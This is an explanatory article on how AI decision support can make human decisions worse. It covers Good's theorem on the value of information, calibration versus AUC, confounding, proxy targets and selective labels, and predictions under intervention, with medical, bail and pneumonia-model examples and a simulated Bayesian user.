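# How AI decision support can make human decisions worse

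## Decision support and why more information can make decisions worse

In AI decision support, a model supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the decision. The model may be a short equation, a neural network that reads X-rays, or a chatbot. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of how people learn from such predictions, lists uses in healthcare, education, policing, the courts and child welfare.

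People may make worse decisions with a model's predictions than without them. The argument for providing predictions is that a model draws on more past cases than any one person has seen, while the person often has facts about the present case that the model lacks. Since the person can ignore a prediction that seems worthless, the help should improve decisions or, at worst, leave them unchanged. This can be proved under certain conditions, but in practice those conditions can fail, and decisions may then get worse.

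A doctor deciding whether to prescribe drugs for mildly raised blood pressure can use a set of equations called PREVENT to estimate the patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) puts the threshold for starting drugs at 7.5%. Below that, according to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025), the patient first tries three to six months of lifestyle changes.

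A judge deciding whether to release or detain an arrested person before trial may have a score too. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the US pretrial policy project APPR, describes how the Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors to predict whether the person will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent crime. The judge typically also knows the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, and the person's family ties and housing, and may hear both sides argue. APPR stresses that the final decision always lies with the judge.

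The third case is a person with a severe headache who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital. The chatbot answers in words ("more likely a migraine than anything dangerous"), often without a probability or any record of how often such answers are right. The person then goes to hospital or stays at home.

In an automated decision, the model's output determines the result and nobody judges the individual case. For example, a bank automates the decision when its software blocks every card payment above a set fraud score. If the software instead shows the score to an investigator who decides whether to block the payment, it is decision support, even if the investigator nearly always follows the score.

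### How far a prediction should move a person

The right response to a prediction depends partly on the prior, which is what the person believes before seeing it, including beliefs about the model and its training data. It also depends on the likelihood ratio: how often this output appears when the condition is present, divided by how often it appears when the condition is absent. Bayes' rule joins the two. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not (20% is odds of 1 to 4):

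posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a model that flags 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 70, so it raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 70:999, a probability of only 6.5%. If a doctor with the same error rates independently suspects the disease as well, the odds grow by another factor of 70 and the probability rises to 83.1%. But if the doctor and the model both reacted to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second opinion adds little and the probability stays near 6.5%.

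Real users seldom have the numbers that Bayes' rule requires. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". Participants changed their beliefs most when the verdict contradicted a near-certain belief, and less when they had been unsure, whether or not they had received the AI's error rates. Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio produces the opposite pattern. A ratio of 4 raises a belief of 50% to 80%, but a belief of 5% only to about 17%. This suggests that the rule with a fixed ratio poorly describes how people respond to a bare recommendation. It does not prove that participants without the error rates made a mistake, since a person who has no idea how a recommendation arises has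 no single correct ratio to apply.

Two measures describe the quality of a model's probabilities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is calibrated, one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% has the event. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model gives risks of 12% and 6% to two patients who later have heart attacks, and 8% and 3% to two who don't. There are four ways to pair a patient who has a heart attack with one who doesn't, and the model ranks three of these pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

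A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other. A model that assigns everyone the population average is calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving all four scores above leaves the AUC at 0.75, but the patient at 12% drops to 6%, below the 7.5% threshold for drugs. A doctor who relies on the threshold would withhold treatment because of an error that does not change the AUC.

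### Better than the person, or better than both

A good model may not help people make better decisions, so separate terms describe how well the assisted person does. Augmentation means that the assisted person does better than the same person unaided. Complementarity means that the assisted person does better than both the unaided person and the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. This is augmentation without complementarity, which was also the average result across the experiments the paper pooled. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%, which is complementarity.

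Augmentation is easier to achieve than complementarity. If the model is more accurate than the person, always following it achieves augmentation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside. Complementarity has the weakness of being purely relative. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that an unskilled person and an inaccurate model can achieve it by being less bad together. For example, the person might be 30% accurate alone, the model 35%, and the team 40%. The failure that matters most here is what Amin and colleagues call impairment, the opposite of augmentation, in which the person would have done better without the model.

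### The theorem that free information cannot hurt

On the classical account, more information should not make decisions worse. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never lowers their expected payoff by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook.

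For example, a doctor must decide whether to treat each of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. Treating a healthy patient causes 1 unit of harm, and leaving a sick one untreated causes 3. The best rule is to treat when the odds of disease exceed the harm from a false positive divided by the harm from a false negative. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the rule for radiologists. In this example, the threshold is odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Without a model, each patient's probability of disease is 20%, so the doctor treats nobody, which causes 600 units of harm.

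We can now add a model to the example. An accurate model and a weak one might both flag 70% of the sick, but the accurate one flags 10% of the healthy and the weak one flags 60%.

| Group of patients | Cost of treating them | Cost of not treating them |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, no model | 800 | 600 |
| Accurate model, 220 flagged | 80 | 420 |
| Accurate model, 780 not flagged | 720 | 180 |
| Weak model, 620 flagged | 480 | 420 |
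| Weak model, 380 not flagged | 320 | 180 |

With the accurate model, the doctor treats only the flagged patients, and the cost falls from 600 to 80 + 180 = 260. With the weak model, a flag raises the probability of disease only from 20% to 22.6%, still below the 25% treatment threshold. A doctor who understands this treats nobody, so the cost stays at 600 and the model neither helps nor harms.

The general proof has the same shape. Let g(k, j) be the expected payoff of action j in cases with prediction k, weighted by how often k occurs. With the prediction, the decider picks the best action for each k separately; without it, one action must serve for all. And

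Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

because anyone who can choose separately for each k may still choose the same action every time. That is the precise sense in which a person can ignore information. The inequality is strict only if different predictions call for different actions.

The mathematician David Blackwell generalised the point in the early 1950s. One source of information is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Every Bayesian does at least as well with the more informative source, whatever the decision. Having no prediction is the least informative case.

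However, as Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now*, the theorem shows only that looking first is better according to the decider's own prior beliefs. Suppose the doctor has the weak model and mistakes it for the accurate one. The doctor treats all 620 flagged patients, for a total of 480 + 180 = 660, which is worse than the 600 with no model. The doctor calculated correctly, but from a mistaken belief that the model was accurate, which implied a total of 260. (The number of flags might reveal the mistake, but only after many patients.) Hosiasson's 1931 argument, as Torsell reconstructs it, showed that more evidence never lowers a person's actual gains, provided that the person's probabilities equal the real frequencies.

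It also matters whether a person overreacts or underreacts to information. The doctor in the example overreacts, moving from 20% to 64% on evidence that warrants 22.6%. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that information can cause an arbitrarily large loss for anyone who overreacts, depending on the decision they face. A person who consistently moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct belief misses gains but is never worse off on average than with no information.

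Even so, that cautious person can lose from an upgrade. In Whitmeyer's example, an action pays 20 if some state holds and loses 30 if it does not, so it is worth taking when the probability of that state is above 60%. The person starts at 50% and always shifts their belief half as far as the evidence justifies. If a coarse source justifies a belief of either 0% or 75%, the person ends up believing 25% or 62.5%. They act at 62.5% and earn 5 on average. A finer source splits the 75% cases into 62.5% and 87.5%. The person now believes about 56% or 69% in those cases, acts only at 69%, and earns about 4.6 on average. A better model can therefore lead to worse decisions than its predecessor while still being better than no model.

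### Five conditions behind the theorem

AI predictions can make even experts' decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists' average performance did not improve, and it fell for a range of predictions, mainly where the AI was uncertain. This could not have happened if the theorem's five conditions had held. Each pitfall of decision support breaks at least one of them.

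1. The decider has correct beliefs about the model and the data behind it. Mistaking the weak model for the accurate one broke this condition. So can a wrong belief about the training data. Nyberg and colleagues imagine a doctor whose cancer patient has, by a model's forecast, two months to live. If past patients received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend life; if they received the heaviest treatment, palliative care is the better choice. Giving a model too much or too little weight belongs here as well, since it amounts to acting on a false belief about how good the model is. A misleading display can create such a belief.

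2. The decider accounts correctly for evidence that they share with the model. A doctor who counts the same X-ray shadow twice arrives at 83.1% where the evidence supports 6.5%, an error known as correlation neglect.

3. The prediction bears on the choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes explicit that the gain is positive only if the information might change the decision. An irrelevant prediction is harmless to someone who recognises it as irrelevant. The trouble comes from predictions that only look relevant. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the treatment effect, the difference that the treatment makes, and a forecast of how the patient will fare does not by itself supply it.

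4. The decider's aims match the goal of the decision, and looking costs nothing. Good's theorem protects the decider's own payoff and nobody else's. Suppose fear of a lawsuit leads the doctor to weigh a missed case at 3.5 instead of 3. The doctor's threshold drops to 22.2%. With no model the doctor still treats nobody. With the weak model, correctly understood, flagged patients at 22.6% now cross the line, and the cost to patients rises from 600 to 660 although every belief is accurate. As for cost, Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as well as money, so an alert that takes a minute to dismiss is not free.

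5. The prediction changes neither the world nor the user. Skyrms illustrates the first half with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, charged with keeping a match dry, lights it to make sure. Predictions about people can have a similar effect: a patient with a bleak forecast may go without treatment and die as forecast. For the second half, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* offers a reader who learns the villain's name before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and so spoils the novel. A doctor who reads scans with a model's help for years may likewise become a different decider, less able to notice when the model is wrong.

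## Choosing what the model predicts

Most prediction models estimate how people with similar records have fared under whatever treatment they received, not the treatment effect. That estimate can be accurate and still lead a doctor to the wrong action.

### Risk and treatment effect

Suppose a hospital is short of beds and wants to treat some of its pneumonia patients at home. Until now it has admitted all of them. These death rates are invented:

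| Patients | Deaths in hospital | Deaths at home | Extra deaths if 100 go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Without asthma | 8% | 8.5% | 0.5 |

A model trained on the hospital's records can learn only the death rates of patients treated in hospital. It predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients and 8% for the others, and both figures are perfectly calibrated. A doctor who sends home the patients with the lower predicted risk therefore sends home the asthma patients, which causes ten extra deaths per hundred patients sent home. Sending home the others would have caused one extra death per two hundred. More data would not help, because it would only make the two estimates more precise.

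Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with a treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use this notation to separate three quantities that a model might estimate for people with recorded characteristics X (E stands for the average):

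- E[Y | X], the outcome under the past mix of treatments
- E[Y(0) | X], the outcome without treatment, or baseline risk
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the treatment effect

In the example, admission is the treatment and the model estimates E[Y | X]. Admission lowers the baseline risk by 10 points in the group where it is 15%, and by half a point in the group where it is 8.5%. Baseline risk would have led the doctor to the right group here, but it can also mislead. Suppose some patients also have a terminal illness, and 40% of them die whether or not they are admitted. Their baseline risk is the highest, but admission doesn't reduce it.

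The example simplifies a real case. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay out of hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was genuine, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

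The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler equation. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew ways to correct for asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns like it the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason.

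Readable models make such patterns easier to find, but editing the models takes guesswork. Setting the weight on asthma to zero makes the model treat asthma patients like otherwise similar patients without asthma. In the invented example, the model would still badly understate their risk at home.

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how it is used. A conference abstract on this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, calls it "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer can use it to forecast deaths under existing care, but a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to send home. Caruana told the medical journal NCMJ that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use, though this is a practitioner's rule of thumb rather than a count.

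### Three ways of handling past treatment

Developers usually handle the treatments in their data by including treatment as a predictor, restricting the data to treated or untreated patients, or ignoring treatment altogether. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows how each approach can mislead a doctor deciding on treatment.

A model that includes treatment as a predictor can mislead a doctor who enters "yes", then "no", and compares the results to decide whether to treat. The PREDICT equations from New Zealand (not to be confused with PREVENT) estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using the records of over 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, they give a risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for medication lowers the estimate to 8%, which wrongly suggests that she should stop taking her pills.

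The likely explanation is confounding, which occurs when something influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, may have led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the patients' risk. Invented numbers for 1,200 people who look identical to the model show how this can happen:

| History | On medication | Off medication |
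|---|---|---|
| Earlier high blood pressure | 96 of 800 fall ill (12%) | 16 of 100 fall ill (16%) |
| No earlier high blood pressure | 3 of 100 fall ill (3%) | 8 of 200 fall ill (4%) |
| Everyone | 99 of 900 fall ill (11%) | 24 of 300 fall ill (8%) |

The medication cuts the risk by a quarter in both groups. It looks harmful overall because most people who take it have the more dangerous history.

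Adding predictors can make matters worse if the treatment or habit being studied affects them. One study of covid-19 deaths used the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK, and its model gave current smokers a lower risk than otherwise similar non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers with non-smokers whose lungs are equally healthy hides part of the harm of smoking. The comparison may also be distorted because non-smokers with lung disease are more likely to have it for some other reason, such as a genetic weakness, which may itself make covid-19 deadlier. The researchers warned against interpreting the result causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective and that France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

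The way people enter a dataset can create false patterns too. Suppose a covid-19 app attracts people who exercise little and people who have symptoms. The users who do exercise will then often have joined because of their symptoms, so exercise will appear to increase the risk of having symptoms.

Using only untreated patients' data to predict what happens without treatment runs into the same problems, because those patients usually went untreated for a reason. If the PREDICT researchers had used only people off medication, their model would again have given the woman a risk of about 8%, which would not be a reliable estimate of her risk if she stopped taking her medication.

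Models built only on treated patients are common in intensive care and surgery. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the main stated aim of 11 was to support the decision to start it. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, was also built only on patients who had the treatment. Surgery may still be the better choice for a patient with a high predicted risk if that patient is even more likely to die without it.

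If developers ignore treatment, the model predicts risk under the care that past patients received. The pneumonia models did this, and so does QRISK3, which doctors in the UK use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. QRISK3 estimates a person's cardiovascular risk over ten years, but its developers ignored the statins that people started during those years. So a person may appear to be at low risk partly because similar people later took statins. If a doctor withholds statins because of that low estimate, the person's actual risk will be higher than estimated.

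A high predicted risk under past care does not show that more aggressive treatment would help. Doctors also often have to guess what past care consisted of. Once they act on the predictions, care changes and the predictions may no longer be accurate.

### Proxy targets

When the outcome that matters is missing from the data, developers train the model to predict a measurable substitute, called a proxy target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost.

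The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm forecast costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection into the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. This was because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, costing $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. In a simulation, the researchers found that removing the health gap between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

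Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Yet each model predicted the other's target reasonably well, so an accuracy test would hardly have shown how much the choice of target mattered.

The case is also a test of human judgement, since doctors helped decide which patients below the automatic threshold to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% under random selection among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% under selection of the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions. Doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

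Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Predicting illness instead of cost gives a better measure of need, but it does not test whether those patients benefit most.

Proxy targets are common outside medicine too. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists a tool that assesses the risk of child maltreatment by predicting whether a child will enter foster care or be referred repeatedly to the authorities. Courts want to know about future crime, but their tools predict arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch.

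### Selective labels

Sometimes the data contain the right outcome for only some people, and past decisions determined who those people are. This is called the selective labels problem (a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from). A court finds out whether someone would miss a hearing only if a judge releases them. As Wang and colleagues point out, a lender sees defaults only among people who received loans, and an employer sees job performance only among people it hired.

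Suppose 200 arrested people look identical in the court's records. The judge releases the 100 whose families come to court and promise to help, and detains the rest. Ten of those released miss a hearing, and 30 of those detained would have missed one if released. A model trained on the released people estimates a 10% risk for everyone with such a record, although the average for all 200 is 20%. A later judge who trusts the score, even when no family has come to court, will release people whose real risk is 30%. Testing the model on past releases will not reveal the error, because 10% is correct for those people.

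Medical records include a disease only if the patient seeks care and a doctor tests for it, so someone with an undiagnosed disease may count as healthy. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a model to predict strokes among emergency patients. Four of the six most important predictors measured how heavily a patient used healthcare, so the model was partly predicting who goes to hospital.

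### When ranking by risk is enough

Wang and colleagues argue that these problems undermine all "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight such tools, used in areas such as bail, hiring, lending and child protection, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each. Besides the problems above, the flaws include the limited predictability of people's lives, unequal performance between groups, weak means of appeal and people gaming the system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show otherwise. Their argument is mainly about automated decisions, but they say it also applies, less strongly, where a person uses the score as one factor among several.

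One of their examples is a student who will probably drop out because of a planned move to another city. The prediction may be right, but extra support will not change the outcome. They also argue that prediction narrows the options people consider. A forecast of who will miss a hearing is easy to use for deciding whom to detain, and may draw attention away from ways to help people turn up.

The main counterargument is older than the critique. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argued that some decisions require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is, while someone considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, then

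dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on Y and so requires a prediction of Y. The part in brackets is the value of changing Y, which requires knowledge of cause and effect. An umbrella does not change the weather, so the part in brackets is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is slow and painful, so the operation is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to enjoy the result. Using the records of 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, they predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% died in that period, compared with 24.2% among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. They estimated that giving this high-risk group's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avert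 10,512 futile operations across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues reply that this delays nearly four useful operations for each futile one it prevents. That objection is fair to the patients who would have to wait, but it leaves out the people who would receive the operations instead. Their stronger objection is that patients who survive may benefit by very different amounts. Kleinberg and colleagues had checked this indirectly and found that patients at high and low risk had similar numbers of doctor's visits for joint pain, physiotherapy sessions and joint injections, which suggests a similar need for surgery. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument but doesn't settle it, because patients with a similar need may still benefit differently. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if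 only the riskiest 1% lose their operations.

A small change in the options can mean that a decision requires an estimate of a treatment's effect, not just a prediction. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* describes a newer model that predicts death within a year of hip or knee replacement, with an AUC of 0.761. The paper suggests trying to improve the condition of older patients with problems such as anaemia or poor kidney function before operating. But a forecast of mortality can't show whether treating the anaemia would help them live longer.

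Bail decisions show the same shift. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the choice between detention and release as a prediction problem. Detention prevents nearly all missed hearings, so its effect on missed hearings roughly equals the person's risk of missing one if released, though detention may have other effects, including on later crime. This reasoning fails when the judge can also choose supervised release, which can range from electronic monitoring to counselling. For a time, Cook County in Illinois recommended supervision for people with high scores on the Public Safety Assessment. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed hearings somewhat more among riskier people, but that its effect also varied considerably by race at the same level of risk. They also describe a US programme that required unemployed people with the longest predicted spells on benefits to attend training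 and other services. The predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares choosing people by risk with choosing them by the estimated effect of treatment. It uses data from five randomised trials, which tested grants for very poor families, job training, smaller school classes and two medical treatments. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. To simulate accurate estimates of treatment effects, Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcome data in advance. Choosing people by estimated effect then did much better than choosing them by risk, even when the estimates were somewhat biased. It usually did better even by the standards of a policymaker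 who especially wanted to help the worst off. But in most of the trials, the information available without this advance data was not enough to estimate individual effects accurately.

Ranking by risk can be reasonable when the action's effect is known, or when there is good evidence that the effect grows with risk. It may also be the best option when estimates of the effect are poor. Liu and colleagues add that a society may want, for moral reasons, to help the people in greatest need even if others would benefit more. They argue that decision-makers should openly defend such a choice on moral grounds and not assume that it is also the most efficient.

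### Predicting the outcome of each action

van Geloven and colleagues recommend "predictions under interventions", in which the model gives a separate risk for each available action. For an asthma patient with pneumonia, the doctor would see 5% in hospital and 15% at home. Such figures show the treatment effect directly, and the doctor can still weigh it against costs, side effects and the patient's wishes.

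The invented blood pressure data show how this can work. Let c stand for whether a person has a history of high blood pressure. Then

risk under action a = Σ_c P(c) × P(illness | a, c)

Of the 1,200 people, 900 have such a history and 300 do not. If everyone took the medication, the risk would be 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 3% = 9.75%. If nobody did, it would be 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 4% = 13%. The medication therefore lowers the risk, which is the opposite of what the misleading comparison of 11% with 8% implied. If the doctor knows the patient's history, the model can give more specific figures: 12% with the medication and 16% without it for patients with such a history, or 3% and 4% for those without one.

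The calculation relies on assumptions that Liu and colleagues set out:

- **Consistency and no interference.** The action must mean the same thing in the data as in the decision, and one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Death rates among patients whom a nurse visited at home every day say little about home care without a nurse.
- **Overlap.** People of each kind must sometimes have received each action. If a hospital has always admitted asthma patients, its records cannot reveal that 15% would die at home, however many patients they cover.
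- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, past treatment must be as good as random. This fails if a judge's decision depended on a defendant's manner in court and nobody recorded it.

Randomised trials satisfy the last assumption by design, but van Geloven and colleagues warn that they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Ordinary medical records cover more people, but they must contain more information than a standard model needs, including the factors that influenced treatment and the dates it started and stopped. Even then, the data alone cannot prove that they include everything important.

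Decisions that recur over time are harder still. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) develops models that estimate a patient's risk under several preventive treatments and keep the estimates consistent from one visit to the next, but the models assume that the causal structure is known. More ambitious systems simulate the whole course of an illness under different treatment plans. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), differences between the simulated courses may still reflect how doctors chose treatments in the past, so clinicians should not treat them as validated recommendations. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) also warns that a model that is accurate under past treatment may still give unreliable advice about other actions.

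People may also ignore a tool that predicts the right thing. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, based on estimated treatment effects, but largely ignored its recommendations.

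## What users assume about the data behind a prediction

The right response to a forecast can depend on how doctors treated the patients in the training data, which the forecast alone does not show. A model might predict that a cancer patient has two months to live. Aggressive treatment may be worth trying if the patients in the data received little treatment, but not if they received the most aggressive treatment available.

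Users often assume, without noticing, that a predicted risk is the risk without treatment. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that offering treatment to people with high predicted risks implicitly relies on this assumption. Many models instead predict the risk under past care, which can be very different. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients to calculate several risks for a 50-year-old starting dialysis. If nobody received a kidney transplant, 59–62% of such patients would die within ten years, compared with about 43% if transplants were as available as they had been in recent years. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was about 34%.

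A screen could label any of these figures "ten-year risk of death". A doctor who reads 43% as the risk without a transplant will underestimate how much a transplant helps. The calculation used only age and type of dialysis, so the exact numbers matter less than the differences between them. Users of published models often cannot tell which risk they are seeing. Of 16 models that predict death on dialysis, five were published with no explanation of how their developers had handled transplants.

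### How a user can learn from a single prediction

A prediction can also change what the user believes about the treatment. Nyberg and colleagues imagine a doctor who thinks that patients like the current one live for 6 to 12 months when treated, and that everyone in the training data received treatment. A forecast of two months contradicts this pair of beliefs. The doctor may conclude that some of the past patients went untreated, so treatment could still help, or that the treatment works less well than expected, so it may be better not to give it.

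Their "2-Step Agent" is a simulated user who weighs such explanations by Bayes' rule. Let E be the effect of each unit of treatment and H the facts about past patients, such as their usual dose. The user starts with a prior over both. In the first step, the user sees a patient with characteristics x and a prediction p, and updates:

P(E, H | x, p) ∝ P(x, p | E, H) × P(E, H)

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) The first term on the right is hard to compute because the user never sees the training data, and so has to consider every dataset that might have arisen and the prediction each would have produced. Nyberg and colleagues proved that, for linear models and normally distributed variables, two additional random variables can replace the whole dataset, which made the simulation feasible.

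In the second step, the user estimates what the treatment would do for this patient and acts on the estimate. The choice is between a dose of 10 units and a dose of 20:

expected gain = E[Y | x, do(A = 20)] − E[Y | x, do(A = 10)]

Here A is the dose, Y is survival in months, and "do" means that the doctor sets the dose instead of observing what past patients got. The outer expectation also averages over what the user still doesn't know about E and H. The user gives the high dose if the expected gain is more than 5 months.

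In the simulated world, past doses and survival followed two equations, where X is body weight:

A = 0.125X + 2 + noise

Y = 12 − 0.1X + A + noise

Each unit of the drug therefore adds one month of life. The prediction model is a linear regression, fitted to 1,000 past patients, that predicts survival from weight alone. The user knows the model's type, its inputs and the number of patients it was fitted to. The user also knows the form of both equations and some of the numbers in them, but is unsure about others. These include the effect of each unit of the drug and the 2 in the first equation, which is how far past doctors exceeded the standard dose.

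Nyberg and colleagues then gave the user one wrong belief at a time. For each wrong belief, they ran 50 simulations, each with new training data and a new patient. They used the true equations to compare the patient's survival with and without the prediction.

When the user was wrong only about the treatment effect, seeing the prediction largely corrected the error, and patients lived longer if the user would otherwise have chosen the low dose. When the user was wrong only about past doses, the prediction did not fit the user's correct belief about the treatment effect, so the user wrongly revised that belief. For some wrong beliefs about past doses, patients ended up worse off than if the user had never seen the prediction. Wrong beliefs about the other influences on survival had a similar effect, but only very extreme ones changed the dose.

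Wrong beliefs about the weight of past patients made no difference when the model was a well-fitted regression, because it estimates survival at each weight no matter how many patients had that weight. They did matter with a cruder model whose line had to pass through zero. The slope of such a line depends on how heavy the past patients were, so even a moderate error about their weight could lead to the wrong dose. The other results stayed nearly the same with the cruder model. Using between 2 and 32 patient characteristics instead of one also made almost no difference.

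### A simplified example

For example, past patients with a weight of 80 received 0.125 × 80 + 2 = 12 units of the drug on average. Without it, they would have lived 12 − 8 = 4 months, so the model predicts that a new patient of this weight will live 4 + 12 = 16 months.

Now suppose that the user knows the figure of 4 months and feels certain about the past dose. The user attributes the remaining 12 months to the drug:

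effect per unit = (16 − 4) ÷ believed past dose

A user who is sure that the past dose was 26 units infers an effect of 12 ÷ 26 = 0.46 months per unit. Ten more units would add only 4.6 months, below the threshold, so the user gives the low dose. The patient lives 14 months instead of 24. Without the prediction, the same user would have kept the correct belief that each unit adds one month, expected a gain of 10 months and given the high dose.

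| User's initial beliefs | Effect inferred from the prediction | Dose without the model | Dose with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past dose 12, effect 1 (both correct) | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Past dose 12, effect 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Past dose 26, effect 1 | 0.46 | 20 | 10 |
| Past dose 6, effect 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The user in the second row benefits from the model, and the patient lives ten months longer. The user in the last row learns something false but is lucky, because the high dose is right anyway. With a weaker drug, the same mistake would lead to the wrong dose. If each unit added only 0.4 months, the model would predict 8.8 months, and a user who believed the past dose was 6 would infer 0.8 months per unit. This user would give the high dose expecting to add 8 months, but it would add only 4, too little to justify it.

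The error has to be large to do harm here. The user switches to the low dose only if they believe past patients received at least 24 units, twice the true amount.

The agent in the paper is less certain about past dosing than this user. Its belief has a standard deviation of one unit, so it can attribute some of the surprise to dosing. But it is much less certain about the effect, with a standard deviation of one month per unit. For a user who expects a past dose of 26, a one-unit error about the dose would shift the expected prediction by about one month, while an error of one standard deviation about the effect would shift it by 26 months. The agent therefore attributes nearly all of the surprise to the effect.

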